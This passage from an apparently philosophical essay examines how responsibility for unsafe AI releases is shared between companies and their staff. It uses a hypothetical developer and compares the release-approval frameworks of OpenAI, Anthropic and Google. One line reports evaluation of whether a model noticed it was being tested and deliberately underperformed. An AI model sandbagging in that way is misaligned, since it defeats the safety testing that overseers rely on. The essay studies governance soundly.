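The argument depends on its fourth step, which Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reject. They deny that there are any responsibility gaps. On their view, some harms are accidents for which no blame is due. In other cases someone is to blame indirectly, like a drunk who can no longer control what he does but could have stopped drinking earlier. They worry instead about a "control gap", where an organisation or a machine has less moral control over what it does than it should have. They think we have a duty to close such gaps before anyone gets hurt.

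The Herald case gives Copp little support, because the inquiry blamed three of the crew and found that the directors had failed in their duty to think about safety. The failed prosecution shows that there was too little evidence for manslaughter, but people can be seriously at fault without being guilty of manslaughter. The case does support the more modest claim that blame may be divided among so many people that it is hard to act on, even though the company's conduct as a whole was appalling.

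List would require powerful companies in high-stakes fields to show, before they get a charter or a licence, that they have the procedures that would make them fit to be held responsible, much as universities already have to meet requirements for accreditation. If the ferry company lacked such procedures, under this proposal it should never have been allowed to run a ferry. The three conditions could let a company escape responsibility by being too badly organised to take anyone's safety into account, and the proposal would deal with that problem too.

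### Does corporate blame hurt the wrong people?

In *The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit*, John Hasnas accepts that companies can bear moral responsibility but thinks we shouldn't attribute it to them. He holds that doing so achieves nothing we couldn't achieve without it and conflicts with the basic values of a liberal society.

One of his reasons concerns punishment. Pettit had argued that holding the whole company responsible gives its shareholders an incentive to keep a check on the board and the managers. As Bhargava and Velasquez report, Hasnas agrees that this can work, since collective punishment often deters people, but objects that it's unjust. A receptionist at Pelham might lose her job because of a large fine, though she had nothing to do with the release. Velasquez adds that the people who did wrong may escape if everyone concentrates on the company. Szigeti, who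 thinks that only individual human beings can be morally responsible, likewise warns that people can use talk of collective responsibility for ethically questionable purposes.

These are reasons to be careful about how we punish companies, but they don't show that companies have no duties. When a court makes a man pay his debts, his children may suffer, but he still owes the money. Hasnas's position is consistent with this, since he objects to the practice of blaming companies, not to the idea that a company can do wrong. A duty is also supposed to guide decisions before anything has gone wrong. If Pelham has a duty to test its models with their tools, its committee has a reason to order the test, whether or not anyone would fine Pelham for skipping it.

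### What only the company can do

Another argument for corporate duties starts from ability rather than blame. Nobody can have a duty to do what they can't do. At Pelham, no one person can withhold a model. The evaluator can write a report, the product lead can refuse to complete a checklist, and A, B and C each have one vote. But Pelham can withhold the model, so if anyone has a duty to do so, it must be Pelham.

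The argument works only for something that already meets conditions like Pettit's, because being the only thing that can prevent a harm doesn't create a duty. A sluice gate may be the only thing that can hold back a flood, but it has no duty to do so. If a company meets those conditions, the argument can show that it has duties its staff lack.

List denies that "Pelham withholds the model" just means that enough members vote against release, as an individualist would claim. He argues that a company's acts depend on what its members do but aren't its members' acts, just as a person's acts depend on her muscles without being acts of her muscles. He quotes Virginia Held, who made the similar point in 1970 that an organised group isn't just the sum of its members M, N and Q, because a description of it has to include how they decide. In the committee, for example, the same three people with the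 same opinions can release a model or withhold it, depending on the voting rule.

But this doesn't show that only the company has a duty. If the chief executive has the last word, she can withhold the model by refusing to sign, so Pelham has no duty here that she doesn't also have. If a committee decides, perhaps each member has a duty to vote against an unsafe release. One vote often changes nothing, though. If five members approve a release unanimously, the model would have gone out whatever any one of them did. List suggests a test that avoids this problem, on which a person contributes to an outcome if her act is a necessary part of some set of acts that is enough to produce it. Any three of the five votes were enough, and each vote is a necessary part of some such trio, so all five members contributed. List introduces the test to show how complicated it is to distribute responsibility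 among members, but the individualist can also use it to blame people for an outcome that none of them could have prevented alone.

The argument from ability is stronger for long-lasting duties. Pelham can promise a hospital ten years of security fixes, although few of its present staff will still be there at the end. It can also compensate victims from its own funds, apologise officially and rewrite its procedures. Miller (2021) argues against collective responsibility in *With group power comes great (individual) responsibility*, but accepts that an organised group can do such things, sometimes very effectively.

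Pelham has promised to report security faults to the hospital within a day. The manager in charge of these reports retires and gives her successor a list of everyone Pelham has made this promise to. A computer error has deleted the hospital from the list, and nobody has reason to suspect it. When a fault turns up, the successor writes to everyone on the list, and the hospital hears nothing. Pelham could have sent the message, and the contract was in its files. Pelham has broken its promise and owes the hospital an apology even if it has a good excuse.

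Perhaps the successor also failed in her duty, in the objective sense that ignores what people could have known, because her job was to write to everyone to whom Pelham had made the promise. So this isn't a clean case of a company failing alone. But she never promised the hospital anything, and she had a duty to write to it only because Pelham had one. Her duty derives from the company's, which is the reverse of what individualists would expect.

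Miller could say that this is only "remedial" responsibility, which concerns who should put things right. A babysitter may have to clean up a mess that he didn't make, and insurers pay for collisions that none of their employees caused. But unlike an insurer, which pays for what somebody else did, Pelham would be apologising for its own failure to keep its promise.

### More care from the people inside

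Miller proposes instead that people in organisations have more demanding duties than they would have alone. She thinks we see gaps because we judge these people by the standards of everyday life.

Taking proper care of others requires effort, but only up to a point. If the wind blows a man's hat into a cyclist's face, we don't blame the man for wearing it. Someone who is unusually dangerous or unusually able to prevent harm must make more effort. A person with a deadly infectious disease may have to take burdensome precautions. A dermatologist who notices a deadly growth on another passenger's skin may have a duty to warn him, though a passenger with no medical training may have no such duty.

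Working in a large organisation can make someone both more dangerous and better able to prevent harm. Suppose a car part has a one-in-a-million chance of failing dangerously. Someone who buys one part can ignore the risk, but a manufacturer that fits a million of them can't, because the chance that at least one will fail is about 63%. The risk can be greater for AI. If a model has ten million conversations a day and its safeguards fail in one of every million, they fail about ten times a day, and whoever decided the safeguards were good enough made that decision for every conversation.

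Some members also have what Miller calls "caretaker responsibility". Parents have to train their children, and the owner of a dangerous dog has to restrain it, because children and dogs can't take proper care by themselves. Organisations can't either, so the people with enough knowledge and authority to shape an organisation's rules must make sure those rules take other people's safety into account.

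Miller tests this with a hypothetical car company. Three engineers review a cheap ignition switch. One thinks it's unsafe, one thinks it's safe but has doubts, and the senior engineer is sure it's safe. Company policy has them vote and submit one joint report, which the senior engineer writes. The board follows the report, as policy requires, and later triples production. Other employees begin to doubt the switch, but the board never hears of their doubts, and six drivers die.

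Miller finds plenty of people to blame in this apparent responsibility gap. The senior engineer didn't reconsider despite his colleagues' doubts. Engineers who had doubts did nothing about them outside the formal process. Above all, the people who designed that process left a life-and-death question to a majority vote of three, with no dissenting report or appeal allowed. In another version, the engineer who voted against the switch isn't to blame at all. She also lobbies her superiors, writes to the board and goes public, and she loses her position for it.

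Miller uses the example of that engineer to argue against collective responsibility. If a company's blame passes to its members, it falls on her too, which is unfair. If it passes to nobody, nobody feels pressure to reform the company. List can avoid the unfairness, because on his view a company's blame doesn't automatically pass to anyone. Members are responsible only for what they knowingly did to carry out the company's acts, authorise them or design its structure. The lack of pressure is harder for him to address. A company whose members all feel innocent may never change, unless its duties also require something of them, as Collins thinks they do.

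Miller's account works very well in the ordinary version of the Pelham case. Giving a model a browser and a tool for running code is dangerous on a large scale, so the product lead should have asked whether anyone had tested the model with those tools. The evaluator should have found out what customers would get. The chief executive was responsible for a procedure written for much weaker models. All three did their jobs as the procedure described them but took too little care, so there is no gap in responsibility that would require a separate company duty.

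In the version where the chief executive did check the procedure, and competent outside reviewers had no reason to object to it, Pelham's staff have an excuse under Miller's standard. That standard is high, but she allows that when an unexpected combination of causes brings down a plane for the first time, the failure to prevent it may be excusable. If another plane crashes for the same reason, somebody has probably been careless. Staff at the next developer to have the same failure as Pelham therefore won't have that excuse.

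According to *Responsibility Incorporated*, a company's members can sometimes make excuses that the company can't. The evaluator can say that she didn't know what was in the product lead's file, and he can say the same about hers. Pelham can't make either excuse, because both files were its own. Miller's principle even seems to count against Pelham. If danger and ability raise the standard of care, they should raise it most for the company, which is more dangerous than any of its employees and could have hired ten people to compare the files.

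An individualist can answer that a company can have a file without knowing what follows from it. A woman with two unread letters in a drawer has been careless only if she had some reason to read them. Whether Pelham should have compared the files depends on whether a well-run developer would have thought to, and the reviewers' verdict suggests that it wouldn't have. If that excuses the chief executive, it seems to excuse Pelham as well. This is a serious problem for the collectivist, because the details we add to the story to clear the staff tend to clear the company too.

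To separate them, the collectivist has to judge Pelham by what all its records together implied, even though nobody inside could reasonably have combined them. That standard is possible, but it is close to the objective kind of duty in Collins's gin example. Pelham would then owe the hospital an apology and a better procedure, but perhaps not deserve blame.

### What each side has to concede

On the bearer test, individualists have to concede that some of a company's duties can't be restated as duties of its staff without mentioning what the company owes. Pelham's new manager, for example, has to write to the hospital because Pelham promised to. They can still call Pelham a fiction, as Jensen and Meckling would, but then the fiction is part of the explanation of why the manager has to write.

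Collectivists have to concede that a company can owe a duty in its own right only if it has procedures that can take harm to outsiders into account and that actually guide what its staff do. If a developer's founder decides everything and ignores the written policy whenever it is inconvenient, the developer may have very few duties beyond the founder's own.

The breach test is harder for collectivists to meet. People inside the company failed in the Herald case, and they normally would in the Pelham case too. For only the company to have failed, we have to suppose that careful staff checked everything they reasonably could, and then it is doubtful that the company is to blame either.

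Individualists have to accept that even Miller's heightened duties have limits, and that some releases will do terrible harm although everyone took proper care. They can call such a release an accident, like the stampede. Collectivists will reply that no one in the crowd could have foreseen the stampede, whereas Pelham had all the information it needed to foresee the break-in, split between two files. The two sides disagree about whether having that information is enough for Pelham to have broken a duty.

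## What a company's duty requires of its staff

Suppose Pelham does have a duty to the public to test its models together with their tools. Pelham can run a test only through people, so the duty must require something of its staff. It can't just require them to do their jobs, because the evaluator, the product lead and the chief executive all did theirs, but nobody ran the test.

### How the duty reaches each employee

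Collins holds that a group can have duties only if, like Pelham, it can make decisions in light of moral considerations. *The Tripartite Model* calls these groups collectives and distinguishes them from coalitions and combinations. A coalition has no procedure for making such decisions, but its members openly share a goal and are disposed to work together towards it. Engineers at rival developers who all want slower releases might form one. Any other set of people is a combination, such as the customers using Pelham's model right now.

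In *Precis of Group Duties*, Collins argues that coalitions and combinations have no duties, because whoever fulfils a duty earns moral worth, and earning moral worth requires a decision made for the right sort of reason. The first premise seems wrong, since a shopkeeper who gives correct change only to keep his customers has done his duty but earns no moral worth. Still, duties exist to guide decisions, so it's hard to see how something that can't make decisions could have a duty. In any case, the standard for being a collective is low. Three friends at the beach who talk until they agree on lunch meet it, and so can a company in which one person decides everything.

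When a collective has a duty, Collins derives a membership duty for everyone in it, in two steps. If Pelham has a duty to test its models with their tools, then:

1. Each member of staff has a duty to use their role, as appropriate, to get Pelham to assign jobs that would be enough to get the test done. The jobs are enough if, in a high proportion of likely futures, the test happens provided that enough people use their jobs to that end.
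2. Once Pelham has assigned such jobs, everyone on the staff must do what is appropriate in their own role to get the test done.

Pelham did not complete the first step, because it assigned one person to test the model and another to check the tools, but nobody to test the model and tools together.

A membership duty can go well beyond a job description. Collins's example is a university that has a duty to sell its investments in fossil fuels. Nothing in a philosophy lecturer's contract concerns investments, but she plausibly has some duty to use her position to push the university towards selling. Job descriptions are also least informative for the people with the most power, because an instruction like "be Prime Minister" or "be chief executive" gives little guidance on what to do.

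The duty covers only what people can do by using their roles. Collins imagines that her university will sell only if a rival does, and that she could persuade the rival to sell by promising to wreck her own university's student ratings. Perhaps she ought to make that promise, but not as a member of the university, since she would be betraying her role in it. Similarly, if Pelham's evaluator secretly corrupted the model's files to stop a release, she might be justified, but she wouldn't be doing her duty as a member of Pelham. Membership duties also compete with a person's other duties, and "as appropriate" means that many people have to do very little. Pelham's receptionist may only have to check whether there is anything she should do, and find that there isn't.

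People can fail in these duties without being careless or malicious. The founders may have left out back-ups and checks against other people's carelessness, though Collins thinks it would be too much to ask them to prepare for everything. Or someone may reasonably but wrongly believe their effort would be pointless, either because nobody else will help or because somebody else is already doing it all. Pelham's evaluator may have assumed the product lead's team tested the tools with the model, while the product lead assumed her tests covered them. If both assumptions were reasonable, neither person is to blame. Collins still thinks they failed in a duty, just like a man who lets a toddler drown because he reasonably but wrongly believes he would drown too.

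### Do companies owe as much as people do?

Collins and Holly Lawford-Smith argue that organised groups can have the same kinds of obligation as people, such as to keep promises, put right past wrongs and help others, and that a group's obligations count for just as much. They test cases where a company seems to owe less than a person would by replacing the company with a person. In one case, vandals wreck a coffee shop and its regulars go to another down the road, which profits from the crime but doesn't seem to owe its rival anything. A street flower seller who profits when thieves take a competitor's stock doesn't seem to owe anything either. So the second coffee shop is excused because it competes with the first in a market, not because it is a company.

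Pelham might object that a duty to withhold powerful models asks too much of it, because it exists to build them. Collins and Lawford-Smith consider an oil company that could make the same objection about green energy. They also consider the opposite argument, that we can ask more of a company than of a person because a company feels no loss when it gives up its plans. They reply that people also have projects that define their lives, that companies can change their purposes, and that the people inside a company may feel the loss keenly, so neither argument justifies treating companies differently from people. In *How Much Can We Ask of Collective Agents?*, Collins goes further and denies that the obligations of businesses, states and other collective agents are ever too demanding.

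Double counting is a more awkward problem for staff. Suppose Pelham's evaluator has already made every sacrifice that morality could reasonably require of her, and Pelham then imposes a second sacrifice by cutting her pay to compensate the hospital. One could conclude that a company's duty stops once its members have sacrificed all that morality can reasonably require of them, which would make the company's duties secondary to theirs. But this problem arises only when the company has to pass its costs on to its members, and Pelham can often pay out of its own funds.

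### Before, at and after the release

The table lists duties that Pelham could owe on the same footing as a person (parity) next to what each of the three people should do in their role (membership duties).

| When | Pelham | Evaluator | Product lead | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Takes care not to harm outsiders | Asks what customers will get | Tells her which tools he is adding | Gives someone the job of testing model and tools together |
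| At release | Keeps its promises about safety | Reports what her tests left out | Holds back tools that nobody tested with the model | Asks what the pass covers before she signs |
| After the break-in | Apologises to the hospital and compensates it | Tests the version on sale | Disconnects the tools | Finds out what went wrong and changes the procedure |

Someone who could not have known that an entry applied to them has an excuse for missing it. The duties in the last row arise even if everyone had such an excuse, because the company's failure triggers them. For instance, if two people each wrongly relied on the other, Collins thinks they may now have to find out how that happened and set up something to prevent it from happening again.

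Collins, in *Who Does Wrong When an Organisation Does Wrong?*, adds a duty to disown the company's wrong. When an employee acts within her role and because of it, the company also acts, at least "in one respect". If her role allows her to disown the release and she says nothing, then in one respect Pelham has failed to disown it, and she has done a wrong of her own. Her objection counts even if it changes nothing. Collins compares the company to Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong. Huck's false belief is a bad thing about him even though he doesn't act on it, and an employee's objection is likewise a good thing about Pelham even if Pelham ignores it.

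I'm less sure that this applies to companies. Collins applies it to citizens of liberal democracies, whose role includes saying in public what they think of the state, and most employees have no such role. Collins says the duty doesn't arise if an organisation defines someone's role so tightly that she can't disown the wrong within it. A developer could then reduce its staff's duties by writing narrower job descriptions. Collins makes exceptions for people who had an active part in the wrong, or who joined or stayed knowing that the organisation would probably do wrong. The second exception might apply to quite a few people at AI companies, who can usually find work elsewhere. But it would be strange if an engineer's duty to warn people about a danger depended on how her employer had worded her contract, and under engineers' own codes of ethics, it doesn't.

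### Duties that come from the profession

A professional duty comes with membership of an occupation and applies whatever the employer orders. The National Society of Professional Engineers' current code, dated July 2019, requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". Members of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers accept the same priority as a "personal obligation", and agree to "disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) says computing professionals should report any signs of risks that might lead to harm. If their leaders do nothing, "it may be necessary to 'blow the whistle'". ACM also warns that misguided reports can themselves do harm, so people should examine the facts carefully first.

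Under the NSPE code, engineers must act as "faithful agents or trustees" of their employers and keep their secrets. Despite these duties, an engineer whose judgement is overruled in circumstances that endanger life or property must notify the employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". Engineers may not use a corporation as a "cloak" for unethical acts. According to a note to the code, the form of a business does not change what individuals must do, because real people perform the services and set the policies.

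Pelham's evaluator could therefore owe the public a warning even if Pelham owed nothing or were only a fiction, as Jensen and Meckling took companies to be. Her duty comes from her skills and from other people's reliance on them.

The consequences of breaking a professional duty vary greatly. An engineer who needs a state licence to approve the plans for a bridge can lose it for misconduct, and can then no longer do that work. Many American engineers who work for manufacturers don't need a licence, and neither does anyone who trains an AI model or approves its release. An engineer who leaves ACM or IEEE in disgrace can therefore keep working on AI models.

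A licence also gives an engineer some power over her employer. She can refuse to sign unsafe plans and point out that any other licensed engineer would risk the same penalty by signing them. An AI evaluator who refuses to record a pass cannot make a similar argument, and her manager can ask someone else.

### The moral standing of AI engineers

*Excuses, excuses* (2025), an article from Maastricht University, argues that the people who build AI are central to the business but "marginalized as moral agents". It says that others treat them as if ethical questions were not theirs to answer, and that workplaces let them stop thinking about such questions. The article calls this morally unjustifiable. It draws on Arthur Applbaum's work on adversary roles, such as that of a lawyer, and on Alasdair MacIntyre's account of professional moral agency. It also uses studies in which AI engineers talk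 about their work to show that they feel responsible for more than their role. According to the article, they lack a strong community that could scrutinise their choices, and often a workplace where they can act on their views.

*The Ethical Agency of AI Developers*, a Maastricht study, reports interviews with 40 AI engineers. Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects* describes what Tricia Griffin heard from the more than 40 engineers she interviewed for her doctoral thesis. Many saw the ethical side of what their employers asked of them but didn't think they had the tools or support to decide well. One had to balance fairness against safety, and looked for a compromise without understanding what the trade-off involved. Engineers who object to a request can quit, blow the whistle and probably end their career, or practise what Griffin calls "malicious compliance", which means doing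 the work badly or pretending it can't be done.

*Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus's interview study of 27 AI engineers, is less encouraging. The engineers often didn't think they had the power or the responsibility to address the questions in responsible-AI guidelines. One reason may be that engineers build AI systems from many ready-made modules that pass through many hands. This doesn't quite contradict Griffin, because people can recognise a moral problem and still think it is someone else's responsibility. But people who volunteer to talk about the ethics of their work are probably more thoughtful about it than their colleagues, so I wouldn't rely much on either study as a guide to what most AI engineers think.

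The Maastricht argument holds even if most engineers never think about the public, because being able to do so is enough for them to owe the public something. Griffin sensibly distinguishes this kind of responsibility from legal responsibility, which she would place on companies or their chief executives for practical reasons. She would still expect engineers to account for their choices. She cites the Dutch child benefit scandal, in which an algorithm rated single mothers and people with foreign-sounding names as more likely to commit fraud. Somebody had set the algorithm's parameters, but the public discussion never included the engineers.

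Conscientious engineers are still no substitute for a well-run company. Dominic Burbidge has suggested that AI ethics mainly needs practitioners who know good moral theory. *Making Coders Moral Is Not a Good Enough Answer to AI Ethics*, in The New Atlantis, replies that this isn't enough. The Pelham case supports that objection, because a course in moral theory wouldn't have told the evaluator what was in the product lead's file.

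### "Someone else would do it"

Suppose Pelham's evaluator comes to think the company's models are dangerous and considers resigning. Pelham would fill her post within a month, perhaps with someone who asks fewer questions, and the next release would be more dangerous than if she had stayed.

That can be a good reason to stay, but only if she does the job differently from her replacement. If she would record the same misleading pass, her staying achieves nothing. So the excuse is a much better defense of keeping the job than of anything wrong she does in it.

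The excuse that someone else would do the work also assumes that engineers are easy to replace, which may be false. Griffin thinks that companies like to treat engineers as "replaceable cogs", but she also says that these engineers are in high demand. A developer that pays someone a fortune to stay presumably doesn't believe that the next applicant would do just as well. Even where the assumption is true, each replacement could make the same excuse, and if it cleared all of them, nobody would be to blame for the work even though someone chose to do it.

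### "My part made no difference"

Collins discusses Frank Jackson's example in which everyone is driving to work at 80. They would all be safer at 60, but a driver who slowed down alone would cause a lot of dangerous overtaking, so each driver is right to keep to 80. An evaluator could be in a similar position. If she alone insists on a month of testing when her colleagues allow a week, the product teams may send their models to them instead.

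This excuses the driver, but not someone who can slow everyone down at once. Collins changes the example so that the drivers all work for one delivery company. It's then natural to blame the managers for not building the trust the drivers need to slow down together. Pelham's chief executive can order a month of testing for every model, so she can't use the evaluator's excuse.

Even staff with little power usually have a small chance of making a difference. Suppose an email asking whether anyone has tested the model with its tools takes five minutes to write and has a one-in-fifty chance of stopping a release that would make hospitals turn away 500 patients. On average, sending it would keep ten patients from being turned away.

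Some philosophers think that having no chance of affecting the outcome would not excuse someone for taking part in a wrong. Christopher Kutz's Complicity Principle holds, roughly, that people are accountable for a wrong when they intentionally take part in it, whether or not their own part affects the outcome. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, offers the principle as a starting point for cases such as genocide, where the group's wrong seems different from the sum of the individual murders, and argues that the principle needs expanding.

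The principle seems plausible when applied to the five committee members who unanimously approve an unsafe model, but less so for the cook in Pelham's canteen, who also intentionally helps the company run. Complicity is useful here only if it comes in degrees. In *Organizations as Wrongdoers*, Collins (2023) similarly proposes that the more deeply an organisation's actions implicate a member, the larger the share of the costs of repair she should bear.

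### "The company decided"

No organisation could work if its members carried out only the decisions they agreed with. If a state requires its schools to teach evolution, a biology teacher who doesn't believe in it should probably teach it anyway, because the state's procedure for settling the curriculum is likely to be more reliable than his opinion. Likewise, an evaluator who loses an argument about a release may be wrong.

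*The Tripartite Model* uses the example of the teacher to show that an act can belong to both an organisation and a person. The state's decision is part of the explanation for the lesson, but the teacher still gives it. Likewise, the evaluator's part in an act is still her own even if the company made the decision. Under the NSPE code, a company's decision can even create an individual duty, because an engineer who is overruled in a dangerous case then has a duty to notify.

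The company's decision can give her a reason to trust it. That reason is good if the people deciding had the relevant evidence, understood her objection and answered it seriously. It's poor if her warning never reached them or the procedure had no place for it, because she would then be relying on a judgement that nobody at Pelham had made.

### Failing separately

An employee without any of these excuses may have failed in a duty of her own. But Lawford-Smith (2012) argues in *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions* that a group can be to blame even when none of its members is. In her example, four men who run a furniture-removal company drop a piano on a child, and it takes all four to lift it. She thinks each man has a duty to take his share of the weight only if he believes the others will take theirs, though he may also have to try to persuade them. If each man reasonably concludes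 that the others are about to run away, none of them has failed in his duty, even though the company has left the child under the piano.

Collins disagrees. On her account, the men had a duty to lift regardless of what they believed, and their beliefs only excuse their failure. She thinks that whenever a group fails in a duty, some member has failed too, perhaps blamelessly and perhaps long ago. She argues for this by tracing bad group decisions to their sources. If somebody voted, reasoned or designed the procedure badly, then a member has failed. If everyone did as well as they could, then the group couldn't have done better and so never had the duty, just as nobody has a duty to run 100 kilometres today if they physically can't.

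I don't think this works for Pelham. In the version where outside reviewers had approved the procedure, Collins would have to say either that somebody at Pelham still failed or that Pelham had no duty to test the model with its tools. But Pelham had the model, the tools and a competent evaluator, so it could have run the test even though nobody thought of it.

Collins also seems to treat the same mistake differently in people and in companies. She imagines a Starbucks executive who reasonably but wrongly thinks it pointless to help the company pay its coffee growers decently. In Collins's view, the executive still has a duty to help, but her mistake excuses her for not doing so. Yet when Collins defends the claim that groups never fail alone, she treats mistakes like this one as removing the company's duty. If companies have duties on the same terms as people, a reasonable mistake should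 excuse a company without removing its duty.

There is less disagreement if we ask only about the people who work at the company now. In *Who Does Wrong When an Organisation Does Wrong?*, Collins describes a university committee that unjustly refuses tenure to a lecturer. As in the vote on the electrocution guard, a majority thinks he passes in each of the three areas that count, but all three members oppose tenure. A discussion before the vote would have prevented the injustice, but the rules didn't require one, and the members had no power to change rules that someone else may have written decades earlier. Collins accepts that the committee did wrong and that no current member did. Pelham's present staff could be in the same position if the fault lay with whoever wrote the release procedure and never arranged for anyone to review it. Present staff can therefore fulfil all their duties while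 their company fails in its own. It is still disputed whether that can be true of everyone who has ever worked there.

A company can also meet its duty when an employee fails to meet theirs. Collins describes a team of lifeguards that has organised itself so that if Sandra doesn't drag the boat to the water, Sandy will. When Sandra can't be bothered, Sandy drags the boat and the team saves a swimmer. The team has done its duty, although Sandra hasn't done hers.

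Back-ups of this kind make a company more reliable, but they also make it more reasonable for each person to assume somebody else will act. If Sandra and Sandy both assume this, the boat stays on the beach. A developer that has two evaluators check every model has to make sure each works as if the other didn't exist.

Suppose one evaluator at Pelham invents a result to get home early, but a second runs the test properly and finds the danger, and Pelham withholds the model. Pelham has done what it owed the hospital, but it has good reason to dismiss the first evaluator.

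## How release decisions are made and what objecting staff can do

An evaluator's honest report of a test result can protect people only if it reaches someone who can stop the release. At Pelham, the evaluator's passing result went straight to the chief executive. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published a safety framework that sets out which dangerous abilities the company looks for in a model and who may approve releasing a model that has them.

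### From the test to the signature

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and improving AI itself. Before a release, staff run automated tests on the model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. The group can ask for slower, more thorough tests, for instance by outside experts. If the model has reached the "High" level in any category, a second report must list the ways it could do severe harm, match each with safeguards, and assess the remaining risk. The group then recommends release, further tests or stronger safeguards.

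The chief executive, or someone he picks, makes the final decision. He can make it without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who has the final say within the group. A committee of the board can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision, but the chief executive doesn't need the board's consent to release a model.

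Pelham's mistake would be hard to make under these rules. OpenAI's tests are supposed to approximate what an attacker could get out of the model with the best tools available, and a significant new feature can trigger a new review of an old model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026 written to comply with Californian and European law, also commits the company to recording why it accepts the remaining risk and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. Under that commitment, Pelham's file would have needed a line like "valid only for the model without tools".

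Someone still has to consider the results of separate risk reviews together. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and had divided the work by subject among existing teams. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, concluded that no single team now had an overall view of the risks. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team, and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Nobody disputes that different people now lead the different subjects, so it matters a lot whether Jain's job includes combining their results. A model that is fairly good at biology and fairly good at breaking into laboratory suppliers' ordering systems might pass both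 reviews but fail one that considered the two abilities together.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, staff specialists assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months instead of with each model, though a release significantly more capable than anything it has already analysed needs its own analysis. Colleagues criticise the draft, and their criticism goes with it to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide together. The policy has no rule for disagreements between them, though it seems natural to read it as requiring both to approve.

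The two executives then send their decision, the report and the criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose some of its directors. The board and the Trust normally hear of a decision after it is made, but they must approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. Anthropic's policy provides a way for an engineer's doubts to reach the board, which Miller's car company lacked.

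Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that has reached one of the listed danger levels may be released to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. Google says it has allocated responsibilities clearly and has escalation procedures, but the framework names no person or committee. Google (2026) does name Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases in an update on its responsibility work. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a member of the research institute GovAI, criticizes the framework for not specifying who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Google's own evaluators presumably know, but an outsider would have difficulty finding out who approved a particular release.

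| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Staff, with outside experts where OpenAI thinks it worthwhile | Staff, with outside evaluators as appropriate | Staff, with outside experts as needed |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Colleagues who criticise the draft report, and usually some outsiders | Not named |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a person he designates | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Launch Review forum |
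| Who can overrule or veto | Board can reverse the decision | Board and Trust have a veto if the case rests on marginal risk | Not named |
| What goes on record | Test and safeguard reports, the group's advice and its reasons | Risk Report, with the internal criticism | Risk assessment, plus a written safety case at the highest danger levels |
| Effect of a rival's weaker safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own, on conditions | Anthropic may go ahead, with the extra approvals | One factor in judging the risk |

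All three publish some of what they record. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, has sections on misuse, outside testing, and whether the model noticed it was being tested and deliberately did badly.

OpenAI's chief executive makes the company's final judgement about a release, so the voting paradoxes can't arise. But he relies on reports that other people wrote, in categories that somebody else may have chosen, and he may never hear about a danger outside those categories.

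### The disputed launch of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o, long the main model behind ChatGPT, on 13 May 2024. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had killed himself that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that Altman brought the launch forward to get ahead of a Google event the next day, that this squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week, and that he personally overruled staff who asked for more time. Seven more lawsuits filed in November 2025 also alleged that OpenAI had compressed the testing. No court has decided whether these allegations are true.

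OpenAI denies that it caused Raine's death. In its answer to the complaint, it argued that he had broken the terms of use, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than a hundred times, and that GPT-4o had gone through thorough mental-health testing before release. The Washington Post reported the claim about the single week in July 2024, before the lawsuits, based on accounts from people inside the company. A spokesperson responded that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" on safety but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

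The claim that OpenAI completed its tests that week and the claim that staff asked for more time and Altman refused could both be true. A team can run every test on its list in seven days by working through the night and still think it needed a month to look for problems that weren't on the list.

If the allegation is true, Altman would have been using a power that OpenAI's framework gives him under its present decision rules. The framework requires tests before release but sets no minimum time for them, and its tracked categories don't include emotional harm to users. OpenAI studies how its models affect emotional well-being, but in April 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework because it judged that the risks didn't fit its definition of severe harm. An evaluator worried about a lonely teenager would therefore have had little in the framework to appeal to.

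The allegation is an easy case for the question of independent duties because, if it's true, at least one individual acted wrongly, and the company's breach could simply be his. The staff who asked for more time would have met their membership duty, unless they also had a duty to go further after he refused.

### The commitment that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Later versions were more flexible. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic had to act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level if it couldn't install the required safeguards at once. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a rewrite that no longer commits it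 to reach an acceptable absolute level of risk regardless of what its competitors do.

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it refuses to commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. Its reason is a collective action problem, since the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one careful company stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic accepts that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

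Two conditional promises to delay remain. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's researchers or that have doubled the pace of AI progress.

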